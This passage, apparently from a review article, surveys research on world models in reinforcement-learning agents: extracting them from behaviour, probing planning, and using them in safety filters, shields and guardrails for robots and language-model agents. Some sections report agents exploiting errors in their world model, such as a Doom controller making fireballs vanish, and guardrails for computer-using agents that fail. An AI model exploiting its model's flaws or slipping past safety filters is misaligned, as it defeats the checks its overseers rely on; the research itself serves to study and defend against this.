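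Cifuentes also finds much simpler goals that work for deterministic agents. "At most 20 falls in 100 attempts" covers an enormous number of possible sequences of outcomes. The simpler goals give the agent a choice between just two sequences, for example a fall on the first attempt or $k$ attempts in a row without one. In the corridor, the first has probability 0.2 and the second $0.8^k$, which is 0.21 for $k = 7$ and 0.17 for $k = 8$. An optimal agent therefore changes its choice between 7 and 8, which shows that the probability of a fall is between 0.188 and 0.203. In general the error shrinks as $\log n / n$, faster than before. The example requires an agent that can tell 0.20 from 0.21, so a slightly worse agent would need longer sequences.

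*Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) instead relaxes the requirement that the agent be general. It proves that an agent competent over a fixed distribution of sufficiently deep tasks must encode a partial world model, which predicts the results of abstract actions, such as moving a red block to a chosen position. For an agent that only makes deliveries, the theorem would guarantee a partial model of deliveries.

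### Average performance and bets

Real agents do well on most goals and badly on a few. In *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026), Nayebi therefore limits only the average regret over a set of test goals, and allows random choices too. He turns each prediction into a bet, in which the agent reports whether some outcome will follow a given sequence of actions and succeeds if it is right. Suppose the likelier result has probability $\tfrac{1}{2} + m$ and the agent makes the worse bet with probability $w$. Its regret, as a fraction of the best achievable success rate, is then

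$$\delta = w \cdot \frac{4m}{1+2m}$$

For a bet on the wet corridor, $m$ is 0.3 and the fraction is 0.75. An agent with a regret of 0.03 on that bet must be making the worse choice only 4% of the time. If the odds were 51 to 49, an agent with the same regret could be making the worse choice about three quarters of the time. We can therefore learn a lot from good performance when one outcome is clearly more likely, but very little when the two are almost equally likely.

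In a fully observed environment, Nayebi recovers the transition function from bets on counts, much as Richens and colleagues do, and bounds the average error. The transition function gives the probability of each next state if the agent takes an action. He proves that these probabilities do not in general determine the answers to counterfactual questions.

A world model is harder to read out when the agent observes only part of its environment. An agent should bet on "no fall" whether the chance of falling is 10% or 40%, and Nayebi proves that even perfect play on every such bet can leave the probabilities unknown. He instead offers the agent a choice between betting on the fall and entering a lottery with a known chance of winning. If it prefers betting on the fall to lotteries of 5% and 15%, but prefers a 25% lottery to betting on the fall, it is acting as if the chance of a fall were between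 15% and 25%. With $K$ evenly spaced lotteries and an average regret of $\bar{\delta}$, the mean squared error is at most $2\bar{\delta} + 1/(4K^2)$. For ten lotteries and perfect play, the root-mean-square error is therefore at most 0.05. An average regret of 0.01 raises this bound to 0.15.

Nayebi's bets concern what the agent will observe, so they recover only its predictions about observations. Those predictions would miss a hazard that the robot's sensors never register. Cifuentes can recover the hidden dynamics only because his goals refer to hidden states. Nayebi also states that no theorem of this kind can show that an agent must keep distinctions its goals never test. Value-equivalent models can leave out such distinctions too.

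### Agents that must work out where they are

An agent that cannot see everything has to remember what it saw earlier. Suppose the robot passed a cleaner with a mop ten minutes ago, and the corridor now looks the same on camera as it does on a dry day. If the robot's memory merges the two histories, it has to make the same bet in both and will do badly in one of them. Nayebi proves a lower bound on the regret that such merging causes.

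Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, study the same problem across whole environments. Richens and Everitt proved in 2024 that an agent that adapts to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model, but they assumed the agent is told which change has occurred. Yamin and colleagues drop that assumption and prove that if two environments require different actions in the same state, any agent close to optimal in both must reach that state with a different memory in each. They also prove that if the memory is good enough to estimate values for a family of one-step test goals, some decoder can recover the local transition probabilities from it.

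They tested both results in ForkWorld, a corridor that ends in an upper and a lower arm. In half of the episodes the "up" and "down" actions are swapped, and the agent can find this out only by trying one. Picking an arm at random and sticking to it would succeed half the time. An agent without memory succeeded only 19% of the time, because contradictory training signals at the fork kept it from committing to an arm. Agents with memory succeeded 75% to 88% of the time.

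A linear probe of the agent's internal activity could not identify which environment the agent was in on its first visit to the fork. After the agent had tried an arm and come back, the probe was right 97% to 100% of the time for agents with memory and 50% of the time for the agent without. Predicting the next state from memory was less accurate. A decoder trained on the best of the memories got the next state at the fork wrong 17% of the time, compared with 46% for always guessing the most common one. For another agent, the decoder was wrong 28% of the time, even though the environment could be identified perfectly from that agent's memory on return visits. Some of this error is unavoidable because the agent has nothing to remember on a first visit.

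### Looking inside the agent

Extracting a world model from behaviour requires only the agent's choices, so an outsider can attempt it without the network's weights. Probes need the weights, but they can detect knowledge that never affects behaviour. Richens and colleagues concede that their extraction algorithm may underestimate what an agent knows if it has learned the dynamics but plans badly with them. They object to probes because a researcher has to decide in advance what to look for, and because it can be unclear whether the model is in the agent, the probe or the two together.

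Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) went beyond probing in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*. They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets and one bad push can make the level unsolvable. The agent was a model-free recurrent network that performed three rounds of computation before each move. Earlier work had found that such agents play better when given extra time to compute, which suggests planning but could also come from well-tuned habits.

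The investigation had three stages:

1. For each square of the board, Bush and colleagues trained linear probes to predict from the network's activity whether the agent would step onto that square later and from which direction, and whether it would push a box off it and which way. The probes did far better than similar ones that saw only the board. Each had just 160 parameters, which makes it unlikely that the probes were working out the answers themselves.
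2. They decoded these predictions for the whole board and watched them change over time. Paths grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, several at once, and the agent sometimes dropped a short route that turned out to be blocked and formed a longer one. When the researchers kept the agent still for five steps, its decoded plans became more accurate.
3. They altered the plans. In levels with a short route and a long one, they added the probe's own vectors to the network's activity, marking the short route as unused and the first square of the long route as used.

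The third stage is the most persuasive. When the researchers altered the plan for the agent's own path, the agent took the long way in 90% to 99% of attempts, depending on which layer they changed. With random vectors of similar size, it did so in about 30%. When the plan concerned a box, the figures were 56% to 81%, against 4% to 32% for random vectors. The agent therefore acts on these representations. Bush and colleagues also found signs of planning in a second game, Mini PacMan, and in a different type of network in Sokoban. Whether ordinary agents learn to plan in ordinary environments remains open.

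However, the probes recover the agent's plan, not a transition function. Their training labels came from what the agent went on to do, so they show where it expects to push a box but provide no direct information about pushes it would never consider.

In *Visualizing the World Model in an Agent's Value Function*, Naderi, Akherati and Chen (2026) trained an agent with PPO on Crafter, a two-dimensional simplification of *Minecraft* with 22 achievements, each worth a reward of 1 the first time the agent unlocks it. They then changed one detail of an observation at a time, leaving the network unchanged, and recorded the effect on the agent's value function. In Crafter, the agent can collect a diamond only if it holds an iron pickaxe. If the value function merely associated diamonds with reward, its estimate should rise whenever a diamond is in view, whether or not the agent has the pickaxe.

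In 95.6% of 3,483 test states, the value was highest when both the diamond and the pickaxe were present. The equivalent test for iron and a stone pickaxe succeeded in 87.7% of cases, and a ripe plant scored above an unripe one, which earns no reward when eaten, in 99.3%. The edits also exposed a shortcut in which the value function uses a full inventory as a sign that few rewards remain. Giving the agent a late-game inventory lowered the value estimates in 89.1% of paired observations. This shortcut is strong enough to interfere with the method. Adding a wood pickaxe usually lowers the value of a scene with stone in it, even though the pickaxe makes the stone collectable.

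Naderi and colleagues' conclusion that the value function contains an implicit world model is true only in a loose sense. Their tests show that the agent's estimate of future reward depends on the right combinations of things, which is more than a simple association. But a value function can learn that a diamond and a pickaxe together have high value without predicting any next state. It also registers only what affects reward, so in the one-trip example it would not distinguish a fall from a harmless return.

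In Crafter, for example, the agent loses reward when it loses health, but walking into lava ends the episode without a penalty, and 69% of 10,000 episodes ended that way. In 72% of the states just before the agent entered the lava, the value function predicted a negative return from continuing the episode. An agent retrained with a penalty of 2 for dying stopped walking into lava. Edits that add or remove lava would measure lava's effect on reward, which in the original game is very different from the harm it does.

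### From a model in principle to a model in use

Richens and colleagues prove that a capable agent's policy contains the information in a world model, but they note that this does not show the agent uses that information to plan. For example, an algorithm could extract the corridor's fall probability from a vast table listing the right first action for every either-or goal, although nothing in the table predicts a fall. By contrast, Bush and colleagues found representations that guide an agent's actions in one game, but these are not guaranteed to amount to a full model.

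The algorithm's output can be interpreted in two ways. If the agent performs well in the real environment, the estimate approximates the real transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues show that if one instead assumes the agent performs well by the standards of its own internal model, the same algorithm returns that model, mistakes included. The first result would help an auditor who doesn't know how the building behaves, and the second would help one checking whether the robot has misjudged it. The agent's choices look the same in both cases, so to find out which interpretation is correct, the auditor has to measure the agent's failure rate, which requires knowing the best achievable success rate on goals about falls. The obvious way to learn that success rate is to send the robot down the corridor repeatedly and count the outcomes.

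The algorithm also scales poorly. The test environment, with 20 states and 5 actions, has 2,000 transition probabilities. With 100 attempts per goal, the simplest version of the algorithm would pose about 100 goals for each probability, or 200,000 in total. An environment with 10,000 states and 10 actions has a billion probabilities to estimate, and a robot with a camera has far more states than that. An auditor could pose far fewer goals by asking only about the transitions that matter. But the agent would have to accept arbitrary goals and be good at them, and the auditor would have to think of "robot on the floor" as a state before asking how often it occurs.

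## How does an agent use a world model to avoid unsafe states?

A designer who trains a world model as a separate component can use it directly, without reconstructing it from an agent's choices. The model can predict the result of an action before the agent takes it, so the designer can block actions whose predicted results are too dangerous. The usual alternative is to penalise harm in the reward.

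Suppose the lift is out of order, and the hospital robot must choose between the wet corridor, where it falls 20% of the time, and a longer route. The designer can either subtract 6 from the robot's reward for each fall or forbid any route where the model predicts a more than 5% chance of a fall.

| Cost per step | Safety measure | Corridor | Long way | Robot's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | penalty of 6 | 4.8 | 5 | long way |
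| 2 | penalty of 6 | 2.8 | 0 | corridor |
| 1 | limit of 5% | excluded | 5 | long way |
| 2 | limit of 5% | excluded | 0 | long way |

The penalty stops working if someone doubles the reward deducted for each step, perhaps to save battery. It would then have to exceed 20 to keep the robot out of the corridor, and the person who made the change might not realise this. The limit works in both cases because it doesn't depend on the deduction for each step.

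A limit has drawbacks too. Someone has to choose the 5%, and enforcing it can lower the robot's expected return, which drops from 4 to 0 at the higher step penalty. If every route exceeded the limit, the robot would also need a fallback, such as waiting for help.

### Constrained learning in imagination

Constrained reinforcement learning gives the agent a second number at each step, called a cost, and sets a limit on the total. Huang, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *SafeDreamer*, added this to the third Dreamer. Their world model has an extra network that predicts the cost of each latent state, and a second critic estimates the costs that lie beyond the end of a rollout. If $J^R$ is the expected total reward of a policy $\pi$, $J^C$ its expected total cost and $b$ the limit, the agent solves

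$$\max_{\pi} \min_{\lambda \ge 0} \; J^R(\pi) - \lambda\left(J^C(\pi) - b\right)$$

The number $\lambda$, called a Lagrange multiplier, acts as a penalty, which the algorithm raises while the cost is above the limit and lowers while it is below. If each fall had a cost of 1, $\lambda$ would have to reach 5 to make the long way competitive when each step reduces the reward by 1, and 20 when each step reduces it by 2, but nobody would have to work out either figure.

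But the limit applies to the average over many trips. A robot that took the corridor on one trip in four would fall on 5% of its trips, which is exactly the limit. To keep the robot out of the corridor on every trip, a designer has to check each route separately.

SafeDreamer can also use its world model to plan before each action:

1. It samples many sequences of actions, some from a policy that seeks only reward and the rest from a probability distribution over actions.
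2. It runs each sequence through the world model and estimates the total reward and cost.
3. If enough sequences stay within the cost limit, it discards the others and ranks the remainder by reward. If too few do, it ranks all of them by cost, lowest first.
4. It moves the distribution towards the best sequences and repeats the process. It then draws a sequence from the final distribution and carries out only the first action.

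A faster variant skips the planning and uses 15-step rollouts to train a policy that accounts for both reward and cost. Huang and colleagues tested both versions in Safety-Gymnasium, a set of simulated tasks where robots move to a target, press buttons or push a box without hitting obstacles. On five tasks with only camera images as input, the faster variant earned about as much reward as LAMBDA, a similar agent built on the first Dreamer, and its costs were 94.3% lower. The planner earned more reward than the trained policy when the obstacles moved, but the policy did better at pushing a box. The best technique for pushing was to wedge the robot's head into a gap in the box's side, which the planner had trouble finding.

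Huang and colleagues also found that the reconstruction loss and the size of the latent state greatly affected how much SafeDreamer could reduce safety violations. They conclude that a world model contributes more to safety when it predicts safety-related states accurately.

*VLM-SAFE* (2025) applies constrained learning to driving with a DreamerV3 world model, and trains on recorded data instead of live driving. All these systems keep the cost separate from the reward, but the agent still learns one policy from both, so a new task or limit generally requires more training. SafeDreamer, for example, learns each task from scratch.

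### Shielding by rollouts

A shield checks each action that the agent's policy proposes, without changing the policy itself. Early shields needed an engineer to supply the safety-relevant dynamics in advance. *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) used DreamerV3's learned world model instead.

Before each real action, Goodall and Belardinelli's shield runs 512 rollouts of 15 steps. Each starts with the proposed action and continues with the agent's ordinary policy. Critics estimate the cost of what follows, which extends the look-ahead to 30 steps. They allowed a 10% chance of a violation but kept a margin of 9 percentage points for errors in the estimate. An action therefore passes only if at least 99% of the rollouts are free of violations, so no more than 5 of the 512 may contain one. If the action fails, a backup policy takes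 over. This policy also learns inside the world model, but it minimises cost and ignores reward. For the wet corridor, an accurate model would predict a fall in about 102 of the 512 rollouts, so the shield would block the action.

Goodall and Belardinelli prove that this estimate is reliable if the world model is accurate enough. With the settings above, the predicted distribution of next states would have to be within 0.003 of the true one in every state. Even then, the theorem guarantees with only 75% confidence that the estimated probability is within 0.09 of the true one. They call the accuracy assumption "quite strong" and suggest that accuracy only in the states that matter for safety may be enough.

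They tested the shield on five Atari games, using labels from earlier research that marked certain states as violations. In *Seaquest*, for example, the player's submarine must not get hit, run out of oxygen or surface without a rescued diver. Over 10 million steps of training, the shielded agent committed fewer violations than plain DreamerV3 in every game, from 21% fewer in *Enduro* to 97% fewer in *Kung-Fu Master*. A version of DreamerV3 with a Lagrangian penalty committed more violations than plain DreamerV3 in two of the games.

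The shield did not meaningfully lower the agent's best scores, and in *Seaquest* the best score rose from 4,860 to 145,550. Safety often requires giving up more reward than these results suggest. A player who avoids hits in these games survives longer and scores more, whereas the hospital robot has to give up reward to avoid the corridor. Goodall and Belardinelli acknowledge that safety and reward may not always coincide. They also trained each agent only once.

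Look-ahead shields can also act too late. Goodall and Belardinelli illustrate this with a robot near a conveyor belt that leads to a vat of acid. If the robot looks only two steps ahead, it can step onto the belt before the acid comes within range, and by then it cannot get off. Their shield's rollouts also follow the agent's ordinary policy, so they estimate whether that policy will cause a violation, but not whether the robot could still prevent one by abandoning its task.

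### States from which failure is unavoidable

Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, a method from control theory, finds out whether the robot could still prevent a failure. It starts with a margin function $\ell(s)$, which is negative when the harm has already happened. The states with a negative margin form the failure set. The method then computes a value for every state:

$$V(s) = \min\left\{\ell(s),\; \max_{a} V(f(s,a))\right\}$$

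Here $f(s,a)$ is the state that follows when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$. The value is the smallest margin the agent will encounter from now on if it acts as safely as it can. States with a negative value form the unsafe set.

Suppose the hospital robot is rolling towards a staircase and needs 2 metres to stop, and the margin is its distance from the top step. At 3 metres, it can stop with 1 metre to spare, so the value is 1. At 1 metre, the margin is still positive because the robot hasn't fallen, so it is not yet in the failure set. But the value is negative, and the robot is already in the unsafe set, because even full braking will take it over the edge.

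A safety value function takes the minimum safety margin over time, so nothing that happens before or after a failure can raise its value. An ordinary value function adds up rewards, so an agent can make up for a fall with enough deliveries.

The same calculation yields a safety policy, which always takes the action that leads to the highest value. A safety filter then combines it with the agent's ordinary policy:

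$$a_{\text{executed}} = \begin{cases} a_{\text{proposed}} & \text{if } V(s') > \epsilon \\ a_{\text{safe}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

In this rule, $s'$ is the predicted state after the proposed action, $a_{\text{safe}}$ is the safety policy's choice, and $\epsilon$ is a small buffer against errors. The value function doesn't depend on the task, so the same filter can supervise any policy or a person with a remote control.

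### Reachability in latent space

Exact reachability analysis requires equations for the robot's motion and is practical only with a few variables. It can keep a car from hitting a wall, but it can't keep a robot from spilling a bag of sweets, because nobody has a practical formula for when the sweets will spill. In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) use the fact that a person can easily recognise a spill in a picture.

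The researchers first train a world model on recordings that include failures. People then label images as failures or not, and a classifier learns to apply those labels to latent states. This classifier supplies the margin function. Finally, reinforcement learning inside the world model learns the value function and the safety policy. In the simplest experiment, the researchers cut each rollout off after 25 steps to stop the predictions from drifting too far from the training data. The robot can learn to avoid spills this way without causing any beyond those already recorded.

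If the world model is random, the recursion averages the value over possible next states, which can hide an unlikely failure. If the value is 1 when the robot is upright beyond the wet corridor and −1 when it has fallen, a 20% chance of falling gives an average of 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. This is above the buffer of 0.4 that Nakamura and colleagues used in one simulation, so the filter would let the robot go in. They mention using the worst of several sampled outcomes as a remedy. With ten samples, at least one would contain a fall 89% of the time.

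The simplest test used a simulated car that moves at constant speed and has to steer around a round obstacle. This problem is small enough to solve exactly, so the researchers could compare their results with the correct answer. They trained one filter on camera images and the car's heading, and another on the car's true state. The image-based filter classified states as safe or unsafe with an F1 score of 0.984, compared with 0.987 for the true-state filter. F1 combines the rates of false alarms and missed cases, and a perfect score is 1. From 250 starting positions where a collision was avoidable, the image-based safety policy avoided it in 240 and the true-state policy in 246. The image-based filter was more cautious. It wrongly passed 0.3% of states as safe, compared with 1.1% for the true-state filter, and wrongly flagged 2.1% as unsafe, compared with 0.8%.

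In a harder simulation, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones. It could touch, push and tilt the red blocks, but not topple them. In one recorded failure, the value function turned negative at step 14, when the blocks began to tip. The classifier detected the failure only at step 28, when the blocks were lying on the table.

This simulation also compares a penalty with a filter. The arm's ordinary policy was a DreamerV3 agent whose reward already included a penalty for toppling blocks, and the researchers had tuned that penalty together with the rest of the reward.

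| Method | Lifted safely | Toppled a block | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Penalty in the reward only | 64% | 36% | 0% |
| Risk filter, 10% threshold | 68% | 28% | 4% |
| Risk filter, 5% threshold | 8% | 22% | 70% |
| Latent safety filter | 80% | 20% | 0% |

The risk filter estimates the probability that an action will lead to a violation and blocks the action if that probability is above a threshold. Lowering the threshold from 10% to 5% prevented few additional accidents but stopped the arm from finishing most of its attempts. The latent safety filter had the fewest accidents and left no attempt unfinished. Each method had only 50 runs, so the fall in the accident rate from 36% to 20% is a difference between 18 accidents and 10, which is encouraging but not conclusive.

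Nakamura and colleagues next tested a real robot arm with an open bag of Skittles. They trained the world model on 1,300 recordings: 1,000 of random movement, 150 of safe grasps and 150 of spills. They then trained an unsafe policy on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end while a hidden seal kept the sweets in. Without the seal, this policy spilled sweets in 11 of 15 runs, often losing about 85% of the bag. With the filter, it spilled sweets in 4 of 15, losing a single sweet in three of those runs and 24% of the bag in the fourth.

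The filter did not interfere with a well-trained policy, which dropped one sweet in 15 runs both with and without it. When a human operator was in control, the filter stopped them from yanking up the closed end of the bag, slowed side-to-side movements and did not interfere when they held the open end. It still prevented spills when the researchers changed the colour of the Skittles bag or put a black cloth on the table. It failed with two kinds of M&M's, which come in stiffer bags.

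### Filters that adjust an action instead of replacing it

A filter that switches to the safety policy can leave the robot stuck. If the task is to lift a bag, for example, the safety policy moves the arm away from danger but isn't designed to lift the bag. The ordinary policy then attempts the same dangerous lift, and the filter intervenes again. *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (Nakamura, Bishop and colleagues, 2025) presents a filter that instead searches for the smallest change to the proposed action that would keep the robot safe.

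It uses a control barrier function, which limits how fast the robot may approach danger. If $B(s)$ is positive in safe states, an action is acceptable when

$$B(f(s,a)) \ge \alpha B(s)$$

for some $\alpha$ between 0 and 1. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a robot in a state with a value of 1 may move to one with a value of 0.9 but no lower, and from there to 0.81. The filter chooses the acceptable action closest to the proposed one. In principle, the reachability value function can serve as $B$.

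Value functions from the earlier latent filters do not work well for this purpose, for two reasons. First, a classifier's output jumps from safe to failed with little in between, so the value hardly changes until the robot is almost at the boundary. The new method uses the same yes-or-no labels but trains the margin function to change gradually between safe and failed examples. Second, the value function learns mainly from the safety policy's cautious actions, but the filter has to evaluate the ordinary policy's actions. The new method therefore trains the value function on an equal mixture of actions from the two policies.

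Each filter was tested on the bag of Skittles in 60 trials. With no filter, the policy spilled in 62% of trials and succeeded in the other 38%. The switching filter prevented every spill but succeeded in only 38% of trials and stalled in the other 62%. The smooth filter also prevented every spill, and it succeeded in 80% of trials. Without the gradual margin function, a smooth filter did no better than the switching filter.

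During these trials, the smooth filter evaluated candidate actions directly with the value function instead of running the world model forward. Evaluating 7,600 candidates this way took about 10 milliseconds. Predicting the next state for 30 candidates took 115 milliseconds, and the computer ran out of memory at 50. The value function had learned during training from experience supplied by the world model.

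Predicting the next state at run time may add little to a safety filter. *Latent Safety Filtering for Humanoid Locomotion* (Li, 2026) compared reachability filters for a simulated humanoid robot with and without a one-step prediction from a world model. Adding the prediction reduced the share of trials with a collision from 30% to 27% for a camera-based filter. It raised the share from 20% to 23% for a filter that used LiDAR, which measures distances with a laser, and from 18% to 19% for one that used both sensors. These changes are small compared with the effect of the filters themselves, since the robot collided in 49% of trials without a filter.

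### One filter for many rules or many robots

A latent safety filter normally needs a new value function for each new rule. *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026) trains one filter that takes its rule as a sentence, such as "avoid the milk box". The filter uses reachability on a latent representation from a pretrained robot model, but it was trained on runs in a simulator, not on trajectories generated by a world model.

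In a task where an arm moves a block past other objects, the filter reduced collisions with the objects named in the rule from 76% of runs to 46%, but successful deliveries fell from 100% to 40%. Perception was part of the difficulty, because a filter given the objects' true positions had the same collision rate but a success rate of 60%. The filter responded to the rule's wording. When the controller steered the arm towards an object, the arm touched it in 74% of runs if the rule did not mention it and in 26% if the rule said to avoid it. For objects absent from training, the rates were 60% and 52%, so the wording made little difference.

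The filter did better with rules about order. In a block-stacking task, the controller always reached for the wrong block unless the filter intervened. With a rule such as "grasp the red cube", the robot picked up blocks in the right order in 80% of runs with three blocks and 64% with four, but it never completed the four-block stack.

*CrossSafe*, by the same researchers (Tabbara, Yang and Sibai, 2026), trains one filter for several robots. The same hand movement can swing one robot's elbow into an obstacle and leave another's clear, so the filter represents a robot as a sequence of links, with the position and speed of each one. The researchers trained it on four of five simulated two-armed robots at a time and tested it on all five. The filter reduced the average collision rate from 64.1% to 39.8% on the robots used in training and to 49.8% on the robot left out. However, one robot, Piper,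 collided more often with the filter than without it when it was left out of training. Task success also fell, from 32.2% to 23.7% on the training robots and to 29.4% on the robot left out. These collision rates are too high for a hospital, but they suggest that some knowledge about avoiding obstacles carries over from one robot body to another.

### Software agents that simulate an action first

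Agents built on language models act by clicking buttons, running commands and calling other programs. *R-WoM* (2025) notes that many such actions are irreversible or hard to undo, which makes trial and error impractical. Its agent proposes several actions, a world model predicts a few steps ahead for each, and the agent takes the one with the highest estimated reward. The agent in *MCP-Cosmos* (2026) drafts a series of calls to other programs and revises it using simulated results before running anything. Both designs use prediction mainly to complete the task.

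*Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, distinguishes this use from verification, in which the world model screens or rewrites an action the agent has already proposed. Verification is the software equivalent of a safety filter, and the world model is often another language model.

The best measured case is *SafePred* (2026), which predicts the short- and long-term consequences of a computer-using agent's actions and checks them for risk. On OS-Harm, a benchmark of harmful behaviour by such agents, it made a GPT-4o agent safer and more successful at its tasks when a large proprietary model made the predictions. A smaller model trained to imitate those predictions also made the agent considerably safer. An analysis traced the remaining failures to poor reasoning about consequences and gaps in the written safety policy.

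Later evidence is less favourable. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (November 2026) compared agents that received no predictions, agents that could take predictions into account, and agents whose actions the predictions could block. It found the predictions unreliable for safety-critical risks, especially over longer horizons. Robot filters have a similar problem with long rollouts, but they can use short ones and estimate what happens later with a value function. A language model that describes consequences in words does not automatically have a value function.

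Giving an agent the option of looking ahead may not be enough to keep it out of unsafe states. *Current Agents Fail to Leverage World Model as Tool for Foresight* (2026) tested agents that could consult a world model before acting. In one scenario, an agent in a locked room must either break down a metal door or crawl through an air vent, and cannot undo the choice. As the title indicates, the agents used the model poorly. This is a reason to check every action automatically, as a safety filter does, although according to *DreamGuard* (2026), look-ahead by a language model can add high overhead to each action.

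### What the guarantee covers

If the equations of motion and the margin function are correct, exact reachability guarantees that the filter will keep a robot that starts outside the unsafe set out of the failure set forever. None of the learned filters has this guarantee. Nakamura and colleagues write that even a perfect solution in latent space would assure only that the robot tries to avoid failure "in its representation of the world". In practice, the world model, the classifier and the value function can all be wrong, and nobody has worked out how their errors combine. Some newer filters also treat a state as unsafe when the model is uncertain about it, and other designs aim for formal proofs.

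The filter also covers only labelled failures. If hospital staff label only pictures of a fallen robot, the filter will act to prevent falls but won't stop the robot from parking in front of a fire door. The classifier has no examples of a blocked door, so the margin stays positive. To cover fire doors, the staff would have to label examples and retrain the value function. SafeDreamer and the Atari shield have the same limitation, because their costs also come from a definition of harm that people wrote beforehand.

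Labelling by machine would make it easier to cover more kinds of failure, but the eleven vision-language models that Tabbara and colleagues tested missed many failures. The test used 500 images from robot tasks, half of which showed a violation of a stated rule. The best model, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6, recognised 95% of the safe images but only 56% of the failures. Four other models recognised every safe image but detected less than 2% of the failures. A filter trained on such labels would learn to classify many failures as safe.

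## What happens when the world model is wrong or leaves out the hazard?

A safety filter with perfect labels can still let the hospital robot fall if the filter's world model is wrong. A policy may learn to exploit the model's errors, the model may make confident mistakes that no warning signal detects, or its latent state may leave out the hazard. These failures can happen by accident, but the survey by Wang and colleagues points out that someone can also cause them deliberately by manipulating a model's training data or observations.

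### Model exploitation

The classic example is an agent from *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) that learned to play a version of *Doom* inside a world model. Monsters shoot fireballs across a room, and the player has to dodge them. The score is the number of time steps the player survives, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber trained the world model on 10,000 episodes of random play to predict the next latent state and whether the player would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the model.

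In early experiments, the controller found ways of moving that stopped the model's monsters from firing or made a fireball vanish as it began to form. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber said these tricks were possible because the model was unreliable in states far from its training data and because the controller could read the model's internal memory, which is like letting a player see inside the game engine.

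They made the tricks harder to find by adding randomness to the model's predictions, using a setting called the temperature.

| Temperature | Score in the world model | Score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so at the two lowest temperatures a controller with a nearly perfect score in the model did slightly worse than random. Exploitation explains only part of this. At a temperature of 0.10, the model's monsters never fired, whatever the controller did, so the controller had nothing to learn from. At 1.15, the controller did better in the real game than in the model. But finding the best temperature required scores from the real game, and a hospital can't tune a robot this way because it would have to let falls happen in order to count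 them.

*AI Finds A Way* (2026) describes the episode as one in which the agent "optimizes against the quirks of a neural network". Any planner that picks the best of many predictions does this to some degree. Suppose the robot compares 100 routes that all have a true value of 5, and the model's estimates have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the best-looking route will appear worth about 7.5, because the planner favours routes that the model overestimates. A latent safety filter has the same weakness, because its safety policy favours actions whose safety the model overestimates.

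One way to limit exploitation is to keep the policy close to the behaviour that produced the training data. Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2026), in *Deep SPI*, prove a bound for this case. SPI stands for "safe policy improvement", where "safe" means that the new policy does not earn less than the old one. If $\pi_b$ is the policy that collected the data, $\pi$ is the new policy and each $V$ is an expected return, then

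$$V_{\pi}^{\text{real}} - V_{\pi_b}^{\text{real}} \;\ge\; V_{\pi}^{\text{model}} - V_{\pi_b}^{\text{model}} - \zeta$$

The term $\zeta$ grows with the model's average errors in predicting rewards and next states, measured on the old policy's data. If the predicted gain is 3 and $\zeta$ is 1, the real gain is at least 2.

The theorem requires the new policy to give every action almost the same probability as the old one did. With a discount factor of 0.99, each probability may change by about 1%. An agent can still change its policy a lot through many small updates, as long as it collects fresh data after each one.

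The restriction matters for the hospital robot. If the robot takes the wet corridor once in 1,000 trips and falls there one time in five, a model that predicts no falls in the corridor is wrong on only one trip in 5,000. The model's average error is tiny, but a policy that always took the corridor would fall on one trip in five. Delgrange and colleagues call this the out-of-trajectory problem. Their bound also concerns reward, so it would cover falls only if the designer applied it to a penalty for falling.

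### Hallucination and gaps in the data

Ha and Schmidhuber's world model was tiny by current standards, but much larger ones also make plausible predictions that do not match the environment, which researchers call hallucinations. In *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, Hansen and Wang (2026) trained a model with 350 million parameters, based on the Dreamer 4 design, on recordings of 200 simulated tasks. They traced its hallucinations to three stages of the model:

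- The encoder can misrepresent the scene before any prediction begins. Given an unfamiliar maze, it may put the agent and the goal in the right places but draw the walls of a maze from the training data.
- The dynamics model can ignore the action and predict much the same future whatever the agent does. A safety filter could not use such a model to find a safer action.
- Longer rollouts can include impossible events, such as the ball in *Pong* teleporting back into play after a point.

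Hansen and Wang argue that all three come mainly from gaps in the training data, and that warning signals can predict them. One signal measures how much a predicted latent state changes when it is decoded into an image and encoded again. The others measure how much a prediction shifts during the last steps of its calculation and how much it varies with the random seed. On about 9,000 held-out sequences, each signal had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with rollout error. None needs labels or extra training.

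They also used the first signal to choose new data. On ten unfamiliar tasks, they collected 50 recordings per task by steering towards transitions where the model was likely to hallucinate, then continued training the model on them. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score of a planner using the model rose from 0.276 to 0.325. Recordings from experts or human players raised it to 0.362, while recordings of random actions lowered it to 0.228. This suggests that the kind of data mattered, although each task had only three test episodes.

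Seeking out states that the model predicts badly is harmless in a simulator, but a hospital robot that did this would probably end up on the wet floor. Hansen and Wang also leave open whether their results hold for real robots or for models with billions of parameters.

*MEND* (2026) tries to locate errors within a predicted scene. It scores each patch separately and finds that hallucinations become more concentrated in particular patches as they grow. An engineer can log the suspicious predictions for retraining, or the system can adjust the suspect patches until they resemble valid ones. The adjusted scene will be plausible but could still be wrong about where the robot ends up.

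### Ensemble disagreement as a warning signal

A safety filter can treat an unreliable prediction as a hazard instead of repairing it. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) begin with a world model trained on recordings in which a simulated car never enters a forbidden region. When they had the model predict a drive into that region, the predicted car teleported to a safe place. A basic latent safety filter would therefore let the car drive in.

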